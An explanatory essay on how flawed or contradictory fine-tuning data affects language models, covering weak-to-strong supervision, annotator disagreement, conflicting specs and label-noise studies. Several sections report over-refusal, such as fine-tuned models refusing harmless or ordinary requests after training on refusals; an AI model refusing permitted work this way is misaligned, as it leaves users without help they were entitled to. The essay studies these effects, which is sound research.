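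The result is also narrower than the claim that models can surpass humans. Zhang and colleagues report that errors were averaged away, but they found no evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have devised. Lower temperatures also helped several language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, but that test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data. In long answers, choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the most common answer, particularly when people express the same answer in many ways.

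### Weak teachers and strong students

Another advantage a pretrained model has over its teachers is that it may already have learned the right answer during pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a study from OpenAI, investigated whether a strong model can learn a task from a much weaker one without picking up the weaker model's mistakes. The weak model stood in for humans who would, in the future, have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

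The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see what it could do with good teaching. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher)

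The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 when the student does no better than its teacher and 1 when it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6 per cent accuracy, supplied the labels for a student built on a newer model. The student reached 64.2 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a PGR of about 0.42.

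The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-option language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
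| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when the gap was small | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers |

On the language questions, the reward for confidence raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent when the weakest teacher was paired with the strongest student. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered the least on the chatbot task, the task closest to judging the quality of SFT targets. None of the three tasks required the student to write a long answer, so the results apply to most SFT only by analogy.

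### Which errors the student copies

Students beat their teachers partly because they learned to imitate their teachers' labels imperfectly. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student would imitate its teacher perfectly and have a PGR of zero. This began to happen in their experiments when the gap between the models was large. The student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had finished one pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on the language questions by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did.

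The type of error mattered as much as the number. In a simplified test on science questions, Burns and colleagues trained small classifiers on a language model's internal features. When the weak teacher used some of the same features as the student, the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly and improved very little on its accuracy. They then trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's error rate, and it became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, models learned errors concentrated on the longest prompts much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors.

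The most extreme version added the weak model's answer to each prompt, so the student could imitate the weak model by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Rewarding confidence had produced a PGR of around 0.8 on the original tasks, but produced 0.046 here.

Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic because their students had no special training in predicting what a weaker model would say. Models trained on huge amounts of human writing are likely to be good at predicting what a human would say. If people label the data, such a model could learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. Another concern is that the students had probably seen similar questions and answers in pretraining. The image experiment partly addresses this, because the student's underlying model had never seen category labels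 for images.

Later work has mostly tried to explain the effect and find its limits. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), recent theories attribute the effect to the student's greater capacity, stronger constraints on its training, or stopping training early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01. This result holds for simple two-layer networks under particular conditions, and under others the student gains less or nothing.

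*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Some disagreement is necessary, because a student that always agrees with its teacher can't do better. But the assumptions matter, because a student can also disagree when the teacher is right. The paper traces the limits mainly to the teacher's accuracy, how well the teacher's confidence matches that accuracy, and training the student for too long.

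Experiments since 2023 have also found limits. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used image models, the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell steadily as the teacher became weaker relative to the student. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students trained by weak teachers still perform worse than those trained on correct labels, and that a teacher's confident mistakes do much more damage when test questions differ from training questions. It proposes using the weak model's internal activity to learn which of its labels to trust.

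### The ceiling that remains

These results show that a model can be better than its examples, but they also suggest that it is unlikely to overcome a systematic error if nothing in its training distinguishes the error from the intended task. If a shop's support examples all give customers 30 days to return an item when the policy is 14, nothing in pretraining contradicts them. The model will learn 30 days, and lowering the temperature or using a larger model won't help. By contrast, if all the examples gave Sydney as Australia's capital, training would have to override the correct answer the model learned in pretraining.

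Knowledge from pretraining can let a model outperform the answers it was fine-tuned on, because the examples then only have to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models did about as well on many language tasks after seeing five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, which suggests that the models already had the knowledge. Fine-tuning on flawed labels can even make that knowledge easier to extract. They trained a simple classifier, using correct labels, to predict the right answer from a model's internal state. It was 72 per cent accurate on the original model and 78 per cent accurate after the model had been fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82 per cent. So a model that outputs a copied error may still contain the information needed to correct it. This doesn't help with popular misconceptions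 if the model learned those in pretraining too.

Developers can also sample several answers and select among them. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts will be right 97 per cent of the time. This calculation overestimates success on many real problems, because a 30 per cent average may mean that the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. A developer with a reliable check, such as an answer key or a program that runs the code, can keep the correct attempts and use them as new training targets. Without a check, the developer can use the most common final answer, which removes occasional slips but keeps any mistake the model makes most of the time.

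An imperfect check can still improve the training data. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's answers are right, and the check accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. About 66 per cent of the accepted answers are then right, so training on them gives the model better targets than it could have written unaided. But if the check is another language model that makes the same mistakes, it may accept wrong answers as readily as right ones, which would leave only 30 per cent of the accepted answers right.

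## What happens when the examples or instructions contradict one another?

Two careful annotators may write opposite targets for a borderline medical question because, unlike in arithmetic, no answer key settles whether the assistant should answer. Contradictions in SFT data arise in four ways, which call for different repairs.

| Case | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators disagree on one prompt | One refuses a question about combining two medicines, and another answers it | Correct the mistaken annotator, or choose a policy if neither is mistaken |
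| The guidelines conflict | Annotators must help as much as possible and also avoid every risk | Decide which rule takes priority |
| A target disobeys its own prompt | The prompt sets a limit of two paragraphs, and the target has five | Rewrite or delete the target |
| Several answers are acceptable | Ten annotators suggest ten different names for a baby | None |

The training program cannot tell these cases apart, because it receives only prompts and targets.

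### How a model absorbs a disagreement

If several annotators wrote the targets for a prompt, the mixture that the best fit copies is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ (annotator's share) × p(answer | prompt, annotator)

The sum is over the annotators. Each annotator's share is the fraction of that prompt's targets that they wrote, and the last term is the distribution of answers they would give.

Suppose half the annotators always refuse questions like "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" and the other half always answer them. A model that reproduces this mix would refuse half the time. A user who asks twice would have an even chance of getting one refusal and one answer, even though each annotator was consistent. If the first group refused 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the model would refuse 55 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55).

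Each answer would probably still look coherent. Only the cautious annotators' examples begin with "I'm sorry", so once the model has written those words, it will most likely complete the refusal. A reviewer who reads one answer per prompt would therefore miss the inconsistency. Always picking the most likely answer hides the inconsistency but doesn't remove it, because if the model's probability of refusing is close to 50 per cent, a small change in the prompt's wording can switch it from answering to refusing.

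Contradictory targets also leave some training examples unlearned, because a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt can match only one of two opposing targets. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned training examples into multiple-choice questions and tested models on them after fine-tuning. For an average of 15.3 per cent of the examples across ten data sets, the models chose the right option less than a fifth of the time. That figure covers all five causes the researchers identify, which include inconsistent data and missing background knowledge.

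### Wording that gives the annotator away

The share of targets that each group of annotators wrote may differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the cautious group wrote 80 per cent of the targets for questions that begin "Can I take", and the other group wrote 80 per cent for questions that begin "Is it safe to take", perhaps because the two groups worked on questions from different websites. The wording then predicts which group wrote the target, even though it has no bearing on the medical risk.

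The best fit now refuses 80 per cent of the "Can I take" questions and 20 per cent of the others. The average loss on the choice between refusing and answering falls from 0.69 to 0.50 nats, so training strengthens the model's reliance on the wording. If the software always picks the most likely response, the model refuses every "Can I take" question and answers all the others. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would remove this pattern, apart from chance correlations in small data sets.

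Models learn irrelevant cues for refusal even when their training targets agree with one another. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each request and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it "legally and securely".

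A version of Llama 3 refused 3.6 per cent of these harmless requests before training, and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still refused 71.4 per cent when harmless requests with helpful answers made up 80 per cent of the weight in the loss. Rewording the requests until they had much less in common with the originals lowered this to 45.4 per cent.

The most effective remedy was to pair the same wording with helpful answers. When trained with 248 such examples, the model refused 1 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 95.8 per cent when trained with about 22,000 helpful examples from Alpaca instead. But it still refused 21 per cent of a set of ordinary user queries, up from 5 per cent before any of this training, and it complied with slightly more harmful requests than the Alpaca version did.

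### Items, annotators or task design?

A developer needs to know where a disagreement came from to fix it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources into the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to find out which source of disagreement matters most. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, from a data set published by Anthropic. Thirty-three computer science students rated each reply from 1 to 5 in one format, and in the other chose the better reply and indicated how much better it was. The same two students judged each item in both formats. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

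Overall agreement among the students was moderate in both formats, with a kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, they disagreed strongly about different items in each format. The two sets of disputed items had an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement was 0.2. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's own direct choice only 60 per cent of the time.

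Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every setting, and that disagreement depends largely on the format and the annotators. The items probably matter more than these figures suggest, because with only two judges, one careless rating can make a clear item look disputed, which lowers the overlap. The result applies to SFT only by analogy. The labels are preferences, which developers normally use to train a separate scoring model for reinforcement learning, and writing an SFT target leaves more room for disagreement than choosing between two finished replies.

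Clearer instructions seem to help annotators agree. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of safety measures in Llama 2, the annotators began work without written guidelines. They disagreed on about 8 per cent of one model's answers before the guidelines arrived and about 3 per cent afterwards, though practice may account for some of that drop.

Annotators disagree especially often about refusals. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), they disagree about whether a model should refuse and about which of two refusals is better. They can also disagree about why a model refused. When annotators in *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorted refusals by reason, they all agreed in 27 per cent of cases, though the researchers had deliberately favoured unusual examples.

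### Learning which annotators to trust

When a question has a right answer, training can give less weight to unreliable annotators. REALM, the method with which Ghiasvand and colleagues beat majority voting on toxic comments, treats every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

p(label | question, annotator) = β × p(label | question) + (1 − β)/K

K is the number of options, and β is the annotator's expertise, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for complete reliability. Training adjusts the β values and the model's weights together.

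The formula scales each label's influence on the model by βp/(βp + (1 − β)/K), where p is the probability the model currently gives that label. Suppose an annotator picks one of four options, and the model gives that option a probability of 0.1. The label keeps 78 per cent of its usual influence if the annotator's expertise, β, is 0.9, but only 4 per cent if it is 0.1.

Ghiasvand and colleagues compared REALM with ordinary fine-tuning on labels from their three simulated annotators. The table gives their largest model's average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions when wrong labels were random. The same model scored 70.7 per cent when trained on correct labels.

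| How often the three annotators were right | Ordinary fine-tuning | REALM |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% and 10% | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| 90%, 50% and 10% | 55.8% | 64.4% |
| 90%, 90% and 10% | 63.9% | 67.2% |

They also tried errors that favoured one wrong option, and errors in which each annotator always erred in the same direction. REALM did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 comparisons, by 5 percentage points on average. The fixed-direction tests are less demanding than they sound because, by the published formula, some "errors" on the datasets with two or three options are actually the correct answer. On the three datasets with more options, the gain for the largest model with one good annotator was about 7 points, similar to the gain with random errors. But the two poor annotators erred in different directions, so the tests did not include a misconception shared by most annotators.

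On three data sets labelled by real crowd workers, REALM was the best method in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. On one set of Wikipedia comments, labelled as personal attacks or not, it raised a smaller model's accuracy from 84.7 to 92.4 per cent when each comment had one label. These gains are probably larger than a typical project would see, because the researchers had selected the most and least reliable workers. On a fourth data set, whose trained raters were about equally good, REALM made almost no difference.

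Questions with only two options are the hardest. If two of three annotators are wrong 90 per cent of the time, their labels look like those of two good annotators following the opposite rule. The model presumably has to use its existing knowledge to tell these cases apart, and it has to do so early. A 250-million-parameter model scored 41 per cent on the two-option questions when the expertise values changed slowly, compared with 66 per cent when they changed quickly. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that a slow adjustment lets the model learn the errors first.

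For the same reason, REALM is poorly suited to the dispute over ibuprofen, where annotators choose between refusing and answering and neither group is guessing. The method would probably favour whichever group was closer to the model's existing behaviour and give the other a low expertise score. It also requires a fixed list of possible labels, which rules out most SFT targets.

### When the guidelines conflict

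Annotators can agree with one another and still teach a model the wrong policy if their instructions conflict with the developer's aims. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes an early case. Annotators prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when preparing training data, but put the latter two first in the final evaluations because that was what the researchers "really care about". A target response could therefore follow the training guidelines and fail the evaluation. This mismatch would not make a model erratic, since the training data consistently favoured helpfulness. However, the team also amended its instructions during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent, so the data set may contain targets written under different rules.

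Conflicting guidelines can also produce contradictory targets without any human annotators. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticizes an answer using a randomly chosen principle and then revises it, and the revised answer becomes an SFT target. If one principle favours full help and another favours caution, the target depends partly on which principle is drawn. The mixture formula then applies with principles in place of annotators, but revising each answer several times with different principles reduces the effect.

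He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, found that models also interpret the same principle differently. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's principles and had five models judge whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed with one another in more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, generally made their verdicts more consistent. The researchers note that it is hard to establish a causal link between vague principles and a model's later behaviour.

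The largest study of such conflicts is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). A model specification, or spec, is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. The researchers generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. They scored how strongly answers from 12 models favoured each value, and used the spread of the scores to measure how much the models disagreed.

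They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published spec, using three language models as judges. All five models failed in 0.7 per cent of cases when their answers were similar, and in 9.7 per cent when their answers differed widely. If five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them all. In one example, providing the requested information broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions".

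This is evidence that conflicting principles and divergent behaviour go together, but it does not establish that one causes the other. Zhang and colleagues did not train some models on conflicting guidelines and others on consistent ones to compare the results. A hard request could make the models respond differently and also be difficult to answer within the rules. The researchers acknowledge that differences between companies' models could come from pretraining or other training data as well as from specs. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, so some apparent violations are disputes over interpretation.

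Conflicting rules do not always make models behave differently from one another. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, apparently resolving a conflict in the spec in the same way. The researchers consider the refusals a breach of the spec's rule about presenting any point of view, and attribute them to the spec's principles on factual accuracy.

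### Targets that ignore their prompts

About a quarter of the prompts in InstructGPT's SFT data contained an explicit constraint, such as a maximum length. If 30 per cent of the targets for prompts with a two-paragraph limit run longer, the best fit exceeds the limit 30 per cent of the time. The text of each target may be faultless, so a fact-checker would pass it. What the model learns from it is that an instruction in the prompt has little to do with the answer that follows. (Reasoning written for an entirely different question is a more extreme mismatch, with effects of its own.)

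A response that contradicts its own prompt is usually the simplest case to repair, because the prompt specifies what the response should do. A program can count paragraphs, and an editor can shorten the response without making a policy decision. Deleting every such example is riskier if it removes most of the prompts with constraints, since the model would then have few examples of obeying them.

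### Disagreement worth keeping

Some disagreement contains information that a developer may want the model to learn. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible judgments, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. One of its examples is the exchange "Everything ok?" and "I'm just mad at my agent", where readers can reasonably take the reply as a yes or a no.

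A majority vote would keep only one of those readings. Plank argues that removing disputed examples also wastes data, and she cites earlier work in which training only on examples with high agreement made performance worse. She recommends publishing every annotator's labels, along with information such as who gave them and how long they took. By the copying argument, a model trained on all the labels could learn, for example, that 70 per cent of readers find a comment toxic, which is more informative than the single label "toxic".

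Plank accepts that some questions, such as what the capital of Italy is, have one answer, and that telling errors from genuine variation is an unsolved problem. She also reports that learning directly from separate labels had shown more promise with images than with text.

Each user of an assistant normally sees only one answer, so random variation between answers can also be a problem. It is harmless when someone wants a name for a baby, but unfair when two customers ask the same shop about returns and get different deadlines, and possibly dangerous when two patients ask about the same medicines. For questions like the last two, a developer needs one policy, even if reasonable annotators would have chosen another.

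A single policy can allow the answer to vary with the user's situation. The assistant can ask which blood pressure tablets the user takes, or explain that the risk depends on the type, and annotators who disagreed about refusing might both accept such a target. When two policies are each right in their own setting, the prompt can specify which applies. The InstructGPT team suggested making refusals configurable, since some applications carry more risk than others. If the cautious targets all come with an instruction that the user is a member of the public, and the fuller ones with an instruction that the user is a pharmacist, the targets no longer contradict one another. The best-fitting model can then follow the instruction every time, and its loss on the choice between refusing and answering can fall from 0.69 nats to zero.

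## How much wrong data does it take to make a model worse?

Few developers can check every target, so it would help to know how many can be wrong before they harm the model. Several research teams have tested this by mixing known errors into correct data in different proportions and fine-tuning a model on each mixture. In some experiments the model barely got worse with 40 per cent of its targets wrong, while in others it lost a lot of accuracy at 30 per cent.

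### Wrong labels and misspelt reviews

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares errors in targets with errors in prompts. The researchers fine-tuned three models to label reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They corrupted 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training examples. In some runs they flipped the review's label, or replaced the answer or translation with an unrelated one. In others they left the target unchanged and misspelt about a tenth of the words in the text. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 correctly labelled test reviews.

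| Model (parameters) | All labels correct | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% of reviews misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

Misspellings and grammatical errors in the prompts made almost no difference. The SFT loss excludes prompt tokens, so the model does not learn to produce the misspellings, and a review containing "the fodo was terrible" still has the right label.

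Qwen2's accuracy fell further than the theory of random errors would suggest. By Angluin and Laird's calculation, 10,000 training reviews with 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random would be about as useful as 400 correctly labelled ones, which should be enough for a pretrained model to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

Part of the explanation may be that the researchers chose which labels to flip. GPT-2's accuracy was 82.3 per cent when they flipped 40 per cent of its labels at random, but 75.5 per cent, the figure in the table, when they chose the reviews with the most influence on the model. The other scores may also reflect errors chosen to do damage.

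Llama-2's results were erratic. It did slightly better with 30 per cent of the training labels flipped than with none, though the difference was ten test reviews. On questions about a passage, its score fell from 85.7 to 79.0 when 20 per cent of the training answers were wrong and to 52.2 at 30 per cent, then rose to 73.9 at 40 per cent.

Chance could account for much of this. The paper reports repeat runs for only two of the accuracy figures in the table, Llama-2's with all labels correct and with 40 per cent flipped. Each repeat used a different random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. With correct labels, the three extra runs scored between 94.0 and 94.5 per cent, almost the same as the original. With 40 per cent flipped, the four runs scored 95.7, 85.1, 83.5 and 27.2 per cent, so the same share of wrong labels left one model unharmed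 and made another worse than guessing. Qwen2's smooth decline looks more convincing, but the paper reports no repeat runs for it.

The damage also depended on the task. Replacing 40 per cent of the translations with unrelated French sentences lowered Llama-2's translation score only from 52.0 to 50.4, whereas wrong answers to questions about a passage lowered Qwen2's score on that task from 68.0 to 49.7. The unrelated sentences gave Llama-2 no consistent wrong translation to learn, but that cannot fully explain the small drop, because the wrong answers in the question task were also unrelated to one another.

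### GPT-4o with 10 to 90 per cent wrong answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned a much stronger model, GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent were wrong. They tried both obvious and subtle errors in every field except coding. After training mostly on obvious errors, a model answered that home insurance never covers fires. After training mostly on subtle ones, a model said that American patent law favours the first person to invent something, when it now favours the first to file. Another language model graded the answers to 100 new questions in each field.

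The paper draws conflicting conclusions from its results. The abstract stresses that a model needs at least 50 per cent correct data to perform well consistently, but also that 10 to 25 per cent wrong data does dramatic damage. The results section calls the effect of the same 10 to 25 per cent "insignificant", while the conclusion describes a "dramatic drop" in performance and safety at just 10 per cent. Readers can check these claims against the published counts in this table, which gives the number of answers, out of about 100, that the grader rated poor or dangerous after training with obvious errors.

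| Wrong targets | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 10 per cent wrong targets, the models gave no more bad answers than the original GPT-4o, so the conclusion's claim about 10 per cent is wrong on this measure. The number of bad answers rose steeply between 50 and 75 per cent, which roughly fits the abstract's threshold, although five mixtures are too few to locate a threshold precisely.

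The number of answers rated "excellent" gives the claim some support. After training with 10 per cent wrong targets, it fell from the original model's 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law. But wrong targets are probably not the main cause. If they were, the number of excellent finance answers should have risen as errors became rarer, but it was 17 with half the targets wrong, 14 with a quarter and 16 with a tenth. Fine-tuning may instead have replaced GPT-4o's usual style with the plainer or shorter style of the training answers.

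The study did not include a model fine-tuned on 6,000 entirely correct answers, which would have helped to settle this. The point labelled 100 per cent correct on its graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The difference matters because fine-tuning can make a model worse even without added errors. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that models performed best after training on 240 examples, and that training on more examples often made them significantly worse, whichever type of training data they received.

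Subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones when 75 per cent of the targets were wrong. Models trained on subtle errors gave poor or dangerous answers 6 per cent of the time in finance, 22 per cent in health and 10 per cent in law, compared with 41 to 57 per cent for models trained on obvious errors. The grader may have missed some of the subtle errors. The tables also contain mistakes. For finance and health, the counts for subtle errors add up to about 50 answers instead of 100, and a column of percentages shows zero for many of the best models.

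Another reason for caution is that the models answered at temperature zero, so a model that had learned to give a dangerous answer a quarter of the time could pass the test without giving one. Ouyang and colleagues also tested for harmful behaviour outside the subject of the training data, which is a separate question.

### Worse than what?

Both studies used models that already did well or that learned the task easily from clean data. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of starting points. It introduced a way to repair noisy data and measured ordinary fine-tuning for comparison, training three models on five sets of questions with 30, 50 or 70 per cent wrong answers. The table shows results for two of the models on two of the tests, judging the tone of financial texts and answering school science questions.

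| Model and test | No fine-tuning | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), financial texts | 39.9% | 56.2% | 49.4% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), science | 72.4% | 66.1% | 58.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), financial texts | 75.5% | 79.7% | 58.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), science | 82.7% | 70.7% | 61.7% | 47.5% |

The smaller model did better on financial texts after training on data with half the answers wrong than it did with no training. It scored only 39.9 per cent before training, so it had a lot to learn, perhaps including which labels to use. It could already answer most of the science questions, so training could raise its score there less and lower it more.

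Luo and colleagues emphasize an 8.9 per cent relative loss with 30 per cent wrong data. The larger Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell from 65.3 to 59.5 per cent, or 5.8 percentage points. They too had no model fine-tuned only on correct answers, so with clean data the gains on financial texts might have been larger, and some of the losses on science might still have occurred.

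Larger models were not more robust in these tests. Without fine-tuning, the three models scored 54.9, 65.3 and 70.3 per cent on MMLU. After training on data in which 70 per cent of the answers were wrong, they scored 38.3, 37.3 and 40.3 per cent, so the larger models lost nearly all their advantage.

### When the same false answer keeps coming back

Consistent errors can be especially damaging to a model that already knows the right answer. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) needed models with known false beliefs to test methods for tracing a model's answers to its training data. They chose 20 names and terms and collected facts for which one of these was the correct answer. In half the training examples for each, they replaced the correct answer with a fixed false one, such as Chicago for Cairo or guitar for piano. They then tested the models on facts left out of the training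 data.

| Model | Correct answers without this training | Correct answers after it | Planted false answers without it | Planted false answers after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (1 billion) | 24.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 51.2% | 57.0% | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 85.5% | 37.2% | 1.9% | 43.6% |

The largest model's factual accuracy fell by more than half, which Jiao and colleagues understate as no gain. It gave correct and planted answers at similar rates, roughly as expected from training data split evenly between the two. The smaller models learned some false facts and some correct ones, or at least the expected form of answer.

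None of the test questions had appeared in training, so the 8-billion-parameter model had learned to put one answer in place of another, not just memorised individual false sentences. When half of GPT-4o's training answers were wrong in many different ways, only about a tenth of the answers it gave afterwards were poor or dangerous. However, the two experiments also used different models and grading methods, and Jiao and colleagues trained for five passes through the data, whereas GPT-4o had only one.

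### Why shared patterns come first

The number of passes over the training data matters because models often fit correct and wrong targets at different times. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), a study of image classifiers, reports that they learn simple patterns before they memorise individual examples. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, attributes this to the way weight updates combine. Updates from examples that share a pattern point in the same direction and add up, while updates from odd examples point in different directions and largely cancel out.

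A small calculation shows why this phase ends. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.1. Of 100 training examples, 95 follow a rule and five have random wrong targets. By the slope rule, each example pushes its target's score up in proportion to one minus the target's probability, which is 0.9 here. The total upward push is 85.5 from the correct examples, mostly in a shared direction, and 4.5 from the wrong ones, in different directions.

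Once the model gives the correct answers a probability of 0.99, the 95 correct examples have a combined pull of only 0.95. The five wrong targets have probabilities near zero, so their combined pull is almost 5. From then on, most of the pull on the weights comes from the errors, and the model can memorise them one by one over further passes through the data.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed both phases in small language models they trained from scratch. One model learned to add four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps it gave the right first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, even though it had seen only wrong answers to them. After about 5,000 steps it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training it had memorised nearly all of these answers and was still almost perfect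 on new sums.

The model kept its ability to add despite memorising the errors. Du and colleagues read off the model's intermediate answer at each of its four layers. For about half the mislabelled sums, the model had the correct digit partway through, and the final layers then replaced it with the memorised one. They got similar results with 2 and 10 per cent wrong answers, but caution that a model's ability to handle new problems eventually collapses as the share rises.

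Models sometimes fit wrong answers before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after 112, and the networks fitted wrong answers slightly sooner. Each update used the entire data set, whereas SFT normally uses small batches. Liu and Lu suggest that, with full-data updates, a wrong example can change the weights more than a correct one. Even when 80 per cent of the answers were wrong, the networks learned the rule internally. Keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each unit's weights brought accuracy on new problems close to 100 per cent.

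Real annotation mistakes are a more important exception for SFT. *NoiseBench* (2024) compares real and simulated errors in data for recognizing names in text. When the errors were simulated, models at first matched the correct labels better than the wrong ones, but they fitted real errors from the beginning. Human mistakes presumably have patterns, which a model can learn as readily as any others. Stopping training early therefore does little to prevent a model from learning errors that annotators share.

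### Passes, model size and low-rank updates

*Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that during fine-tuning, BERT goes through a long plateau between learning the task and memorising the errors, while an image model began memorising at once. The researchers attribute the plateau to pretraining, which had prepared BERT to learn general patterns, and conclude that the exact point at which training stops matters less for pretrained models.

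Larger models have more room to memorise errors, and Liu and Lu found that larger networks did so faster. But larger networks could also be more accurate on new problems, because they had enough capacity to store the errors without losing the rule. Networks only just large enough to fit every label performed worst. This may help explain why the fine-tuning experiments gave conflicting results about model size, although a two-layer network is very different from a language model.

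The method of updating the weights could also matter. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the correction as the product of two thin matrices, which at a rank of 8 together contain only 65,536. In principle, a smaller correction has less room for memorised exceptions.

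Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, makes this argument precise. A rank-r correction to a matrix with d rows and k columns cannot fit every possible set of labels once there are more than r(d + k − r) examples. In the example above, that limit is 65,472. Ouyang and colleagues used 6,000 training examples and the review experiment used 10,000, both well below the limit for even one such matrix, and LoRA usually corrects many. The limit therefore does not prevent a model from memorising the errors in a typical small SFT data set.

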